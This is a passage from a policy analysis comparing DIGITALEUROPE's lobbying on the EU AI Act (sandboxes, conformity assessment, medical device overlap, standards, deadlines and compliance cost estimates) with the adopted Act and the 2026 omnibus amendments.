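The Board in the adopted Act can issue advice and recommendations, but it cannot overrule a national authority. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the European Data Protection Board can settle disputes between national authorities with binding decisions. The AI Office that Parliament proposed would have mediated in serious disagreements and coordinated joint investigations. The AI Office in the adopted Act mainly supervises general-purpose models, which leaves most high-risk systems to national authorities. DIGITALEUROPE got something close to the single national contact point it requested in December 2022, and industry has seats on an advisory forum.

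DIGITALEUROPE did not discuss the proposal's existing safeguard against unjustified national decisions. An authority that restricted a system had to notify the Commission and the other member states. If another state objected within three months, or the Commission thought the measure broke EU law, the Commission would decide whether the measure was justified. A similar review applied when an authority acted against a system that met all the requirements but still posed a risk, the case that seems to have worried DIGITALEUROPE most. The proposal gave the Commission nine months to decide an ordinary dispute, a long time for a company with a product off the market. The adopted Act shortened this to six months.

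The adopted Act is close to what DIGITALEUROPE requested on source code. The Commission's proposal would have given authorities access whenever they needed it to assess a high-risk system and made a reasoned request. DIGITALEUROPE wanted access only as an "absolute last-case resort", and cited trade agreements with Britain and Japan that restrict governments' demands for source code. Under the adopted Act, an authority must first exhaust tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or find them insufficient. Parliament wanted authorities to have access to the trained model and its parameters, the numerical values a model acquires in training, instead of the source code. Inspectors might have found these more informative, since the code of a machine-learning system often reveals little about what the system has learned.

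Every version of the AI Act sets a higher maximum fine for banned practices than the GDPR's highest fine, which is €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, including those on data, the adopted maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent, below the GDPR's. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted penalties to be consistent across member states. The Act sets common ceilings, but each state writes its own detailed rules and decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, as it does under the GDPR.

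### Regulatory sandboxes

A company that joins a sandbox agrees on a time-limited plan with the supervising authority and remains liable for any damage it causes. DIGITALEUROPE complained that member states were not obliged to set up sandboxes, and predicted that none would be ready before companies had to comply. In December 2022 it said explicitly that states "must commit" to establishing them, notably at a pan-European level.

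The Council left sandboxes optional, providing that national authorities "may" establish them. Parliament required every state to establish at least one, alone or jointly with others, and to have it running by the day the Act began to apply. The negotiators accepted Parliament's requirement but also let a state meet it by joining an existing sandbox that gives its companies equivalent coverage. Parliament would also have let the Commission set up sandboxes at EU level, but the September 2023 agreement provided for only one such scheme, run by the European Data Protection Supervisor for the EU's own institutions.

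Companies gained more from joining a sandbox than they would have under the 2021 proposal. The Parliament and Council positions both protected participants from fines under the Act if they followed the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Parliament also wanted a presumption that a system met any requirements assessed in the sandbox. The negotiators agreed instead on an exit report, which authorities and notified bodies must take "positively into account" to speed up the later assessment to a reasonable extent.

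DIGITALEUROPE also wanted the AI Board to oversee how states ran their sandboxes, so that conditions would not differ between countries. Under the adopted Act, authorities coordinate within the Board but remain in charge of the sandboxes. As in the 2021 proposal, the Commission sets the common rules. Its draft of those rules, *laying down rules for the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, covers how authorities set up, run and supervise sandboxes.

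As first adopted, *Article 57* of the Act gave states until 2 August 2026 to set up a sandbox, the same day the rules for listed high-risk uses were due to apply. A state could meet that deadline and still leave companies no time to use the sandbox before they had to comply, which was almost exactly what DIGITALEUROPE had feared. The 2026 amendments moved both dates. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, states now have until 2 August 2027, and the rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027. A company with a new hiring system will have four months to apply, agree a plan and test the system if its government waits until the last day.

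## Conformity assessment, product law, standards and costs

DIGITALEUROPE thought that proving a high-risk system's compliance would cost too much, and that the Commission had taken the procedure from laws written for physical products.

### The steps to a CE mark

Under the 2021 proposal, the maker of software for ranking job applicants would have had to:

1. build the software to meet the requirements, and run a quality management system (written procedures for design, testing, data and corrections);
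2. write a technical file on the software, its development and its test results;
3. check the file and the quality system against the law itself, a procedure called internal control;
4. sign an EU declaration of conformity, and keep it and the file for ten years;
5. put the CE mark on the product, its packaging or its documents;
6. register the system in the EU database.

For almost every system on the Annex III list, no outsider would have checked the provider's file before the first sale. The exception was remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, but a provider that had fully applied harmonised standards could still choose internal control, which meant assessing the system itself. For AI in regulated products, the proposal gave notified bodies more to examine but few additional products, because only products that already needed an outside check counted as high-risk.

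DIGITALEUROPE complained about "complex procedures and bureaucracy", and it was right that a software start-up new to product law would have found the procedures unfamiliar. But most of the start-up's work would have gone into building and documenting the system, and it would rarely have had to pay or wait for an inspector.

The proposal would have required a new assessment after a "substantial modification", defined as a change that affected the system's compliance or altered its intended purpose. DIGITALEUROPE was right that this was unclear. For example, if a vendor retrained its hiring software every month and accuracy moved by half a percentage point each time, it was unclear whether this affected compliance. The proposal resolved the question only for systems that keep learning after release, by exempting changes that the provider had planned for in the first assessment. The adopted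 Act extends this exemption to all high-risk systems, so the vendor can describe its monthly retraining in the original file and avoid a new assessment each time. Whether an unplanned change is substantial remains a matter of judgement. In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) still asked for a definition that excluded limited updates.

### Product safety methods and fundamental rights

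DIGITALEUROPE's more basic objection was that product safety law covers measurable things, while risks to fundamental rights are "more subjective and use case specific". A laboratory can measure how much lead a toy releases and compare the result with a legal limit, but no such limit exists for unfairness in hiring software. Fairness could mean recommending equal shares of men and women, or making equally many mistakes about each group. The software often cannot do both, and engineers have no special authority to choose between them.

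*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a July 2021 paper by the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, identified the same mismatch but drew the opposite conclusion, that the procedure would protect people too weakly. Most providers would check themselves against standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private European bodies in which industry has far more influence than consumer groups and which have little experience with fundamental rights. The European Parliament cannot veto these standards, although in practice they would settle much of what the law required.

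DIGITALEUROPE strongly supported harmonised standards for the AI Act, but if a provider often can't assess the risks to people's rights, a standards committee that has never seen the system will hardly do better. DIGITALEUROPE had no good answer to this problem. The difficulty is a reason to have someone else assess those risks, but it doesn't show that providers should have less to prove. The impact assessment by deployers partly met this need, but it applied to only a minority of them.

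The objection to the CE mark is weaker. DIGITALEUROPE wrote that the mark was "intended for physical products" and would often make little sense for AI software. Yet medical software already carried it in 2021, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 extended it to software in general. Displaying the mark on a login page costs almost nothing; the expense is in the assessment, which a company would have to carry out even without the mark.

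The Council and Parliament both kept the product safety method. They left self-assessment in place for most listed uses and changed the surrounding rules in Articles 40 to 51.

| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common specifications | Whenever the Commission finds standards missing or insufficient | Only if standards bodies refuse, run late or ignore the request | Similar limits, with attention to specific rights concerns | Similar limits, but also if standards neglect fundamental rights |
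| CE mark for purely digital systems | No special rule | No special rule | A digital mark | A digital mark |
| Who registers listed systems | Providers | Providers and some public bodies that use them | Providers, public bodies and the largest platforms as users | Providers and public bodies that use them |

A table from the Council of the European Union shows that by July 2023 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to keep the CE mark among providers' duties. In February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE again asked, unsuccessfully, for the mark to be removed from software.

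### Medical software under two laws

Medical devices are DIGITALEUROPE's best example of double regulation. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires a notified body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment, such as a program that looks for signs of cancer in lung scans. That requirement also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE's 2021 warning that "almost all medical device software" might count as high-risk was probably close to correct.

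The program's maker already has to manage risks, run a quality system, show clinical evidence and monitor the device after sale. The AI Act adds rules on training data, logging and human oversight that the device law doesn't specify, but it again requires risk management and a quality system.

In 2021 DIGITALEUROPE wanted companies to be able to fit the proposed AI Act's requirements into existing conformity assessments. The proposal already allowed this. Under Article 43(3), the maker of a medical device would follow the existing device procedure, and the notified body would check the AI requirements as part of it. One technical file and one declaration of conformity would cover both laws. But the proposal did not let the maker skip an AI requirement that the device law already covered, or align the two laws' definitions.

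DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), a reply to its critics dated 9 April, gives two examples of clashing definitions. One concerns updates. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", while the device law uses the term "significant change", so the same update to the scan program could meet one law's test but not the other's.

DIGITALEUROPE's other example, about risk, overstates the conflict between the two laws. It argued that a manufacturer cannot both reduce risk as far as technically feasible, as the AI Act requires, and accept some risk for the sake of a clinical benefit, as the device law allows. But the AI Act also allows residual risks that the provider judges acceptable, and the device law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. If the scan program flags more shadows, it will catch more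 cancers, but more healthy people will have biopsies. Its maker has to justify how many it flags under either law, and one well-argued risk file could probably satisfy both.

The Council's text let companies build the AI Act's risk management into procedures they already had under other laws. Parliament's Article 8(2a) went much further, treating a company as having met an AI Act requirement if a product law already addressed that requirement for the AI component. This was the closest any institution came to what DIGITALEUROPE wanted, but negotiators dropped it in the trilogues. The adopted Article 8(2) lets companies combine their tests and paperwork, but they must still meet every requirement.

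### The 2026 omnibus

The question came up again in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. The dispute was about the two sections of the Act's list of product laws, now Annex I. Section A contained laws built on the New Legislative Framework, including those on machinery, toys, radio equipment and medical devices, and the AI Act's high-risk rules applied directly to these products. Section B mostly covers vehicles, aircraft and ships. For these products, the requirements take effect only once the Commission has written them into rules under the sector's own law.

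In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to Section B. In its amendments of 26 March 2026, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), Parliament wanted to move all of Section A there.

DIGITALEUROPE backed Parliament, saying it wanted "a single compliance pathway instead of two overlapping ones", with the same level of protection. Its most practical argument was that too few bodies would be available to assess products. Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to seek authorisation under the AI Act, according to their association, Team-NB. A manufacturer whose usual assessor did not seek authorisation would have to hire a second one or keep its product off the market. The 2021 paper had already warned in a footnote that these notified bodies lacked resources.

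DIGITALEUROPE claimed that manufacturers had to go through two separate assessments that "cannot be merged into one". Later in the same paper, it described how Article 43(3) merges them, and complained instead that the merged assessment repeated some questions and depended on assessors who were not yet authorised. The later account is more accurate and describes a smaller problem.

The opponents included testing companies, trade unions, and a coalition of 32 organisations, among them BEUC (the European consumer organisation) and groups representing doctors and hospitals. According to DIGITALEUROPE's account of the opponents' case, the testing group TÜV AI.Lab had found that 11 of the 12 laws in Section A contained no requirements specific to AI. The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification firms, predicted a regulatory gap of five to ten years.

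DIGITALEUROPE replied that the finding described the laws before the change, since the Commission would add AI requirements to each of them. It also noted that testing firms earn money from mandatory assessments, which is true, but its own members would save money by avoiding them. The prediction of five to ten years looks too long for rules that the Commission can adopt without a full new law. However, under Section B the products concerned have no AI requirements until the Commission acts, while under Section A the requirements start on a fixed date regardless.

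Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026 to ease and delay duties for industry. The European Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The European Union's resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has been in force since 27 July.

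DIGITALEUROPE got the move from Section A to Section B for one sector out of twelve, machinery. The Commission must add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts (detailed rules that it adopts under powers from the legislators), which have to apply by 2 August 2028. The other eleven sectors, including medical devices, toys and radio equipment, stayed in Section A.

For those products, relief under the omnibus will take longer. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements companies may limit because a product law protects people at least as well. This revives the idea behind Parliament's old Article 8(2a), but each requirement applies in full until the Commission has named it and the systems concerned. The Commission must also request standards that cover both sets of rules. Existing notified bodies must apply for their own authorisation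 by 28 January 2028, but can assess AI under certain conditions before they receive it.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticised the move for machinery in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They described a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, leaving no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argued that the omnibus leaves safeguards against such failures uncertain until August 2028, and that voluntary standards cannot replace them. Under the new timetable, the AI Act's rules for products would not have applied before that date anyway, so workers lose protection only if the Commission is late. That could happen, since it has already missed its deadline for the guidelines on high-risk systems.

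DIGITALEUROPE also asked in 2021 how companies could tell whether their AI was a "safety component" of a product. Under the omnibus, a component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software used only for convenience or efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The forklift's emergency brake is covered both because of its purpose and because its failure would endanger people.

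Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought Brussels had mainly given itself more time. That is about right so far for the maker of the lung-scan program, which has one more year than before but the same list of requirements until the Commission shortens it.

### Standards and time to prepare

The cheapest way for companies to prove compliance is to follow harmonised standards, so the law's timetable depended on when those standards would be ready. In 2021 DIGITALEUROPE predicted that several requirements would be extremely difficult to turn into technical standards, and asked for more time than the two years the Commission had planned.

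The prediction has held up well. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development. The wording of the law was probably only one cause of the delay. DIGITALEUROPE itself wrote in February 2026 that serious work could begin only after legislators had adopted the Act.

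The association also opposed the fallback, common specifications written by the Commission, which it expected to be worse and harder to apply than industry's own standards. It largely got its way. The Council's summary of its position says it rewrote Article 41 to limit the Commission's discretion, and by November 2023 the negotiators had accepted most of the Council's conditions. They also agreed that the Commission must repeal a specification once a harmonised standard covers the same ground, as a later Council document shows. But late standards are one of the conditions that allow the Commission to write specifications, so the delays since 2025 have strengthened the case for the option DIGITALEUROPE wanted to avoid.

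DIGITALEUROPE eventually got most of what it asked for on timing. The periods below run from the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024.

| Version | Listed high-risk uses | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | 24 months | 24 months |
| Council, 2022 | 36 months | 36 months |
| Parliament, 2023 | 24 months | 24 months |
| DIGITALEUROPE, 2023 | 48 months | 48 months |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | 24 months (2 August 2026) | 36 months (2 August 2027) |
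| After the 2026 omnibus | 40 months (2 December 2027) | 48 months (2 August 2028) |

The law now gives regulated products the 48 months that DIGITALEUROPE wanted in October 2023. The reasons stated in the omnibus are the missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities, both of which would have been obvious to legislators without lobbying. The Commission originally proposed that it could apply the rules earlier once it judged the support for companies adequate, but the final text sets fixed dates, as DIGITALEUROPE had asked.

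The extra time may still be too short, because DIGITALEUROPE says companies typically need at least twelve months to work a new standard into their products. Any standard for hiring software published after 2 December 2026 will leave them less time than that.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recital extends the exemption to later copies of the same model. A company could therefore sell its existing hiring software for years after 2027 without a conformity assessment, as long as it made no significant design changes. DIGITALEUROPE wanted this extension in the articles, where it would bind authorities more firmly.

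### What compliance costs

In 2021 DIGITALEUROPE called compliance costs "extremely high" but gave no figure. The Commission had already estimated in April, in the explanatory text of its proposal, that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

DIGITALEUROPE's later figures are many times higher. In its December 2022 statement, it wrote that a company with 50 employees could face costs of well over €300,000 to bring one AI product to market. By 2026 it put the costs at €320,000 to €600,000 initially and up to €150,000 in each following year.

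The Commission and DIGITALEUROPE both based their figures on a 2021 study for the Commission's impact assessment by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. The study put the full cost of meeting the requirements at about €29,000 per AI system, or 17 per cent of the assumed development cost, and the cost of an outside assessment at roughly €17,000 to €23,000. The largest cost was a quality management system, at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The Commission's low figure excludes the quality management system and assumes that companies already do much of the required work. DIGITALEUROPE's 2022 figure makes sense only for a company that starts without such a system.

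Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, three of the people who wrote the study, published a clarification in September 2021 after others had used their numbers in this way. They explained that the 17 per cent applied only to high-risk systems, and in full only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. The quality management figure was likewise for companies that had no quality management system.

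The highest values in the study add up to only about €380,000 for a first system. The *Q&A* of April 2026 puts the cost for a 50-person company at close to €600,000 and says the number follows "Commission methodology", but does not show the calculation. It also uses the number to argue for moving product laws to Section B, an argument the number doesn't support well. Medical device makers, as the *Q&A* points out, must have a quality system under their own law, so they would avoid much of the largest cost, which is for that system.

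The *Q&A* also puts the burden of the dual system at €31 billion over five years for 2.2 million European manufacturers. In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, had published the same five-year total as the cost of the whole AI Act. The CEPS authors were answering that estimate, among others. Spread over 2.2 million companies, €31 billion comes to about €14,000 each, or €2,800 a year, and most manufacturers make no high-risk AI.

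Compliance can still be expensive. A 50-person software company with one high-risk product and no quality system could well spend several hundred thousand euros, while a large competitor can spread the same fixed cost over many products. The omnibus reduces this disadvantage somewhat. It offers small and medium-sized companies a shorter form for the technical file and lets all of them set up a simplified quality system, which the 2024 Act allowed only for companies with fewer than ten employees.
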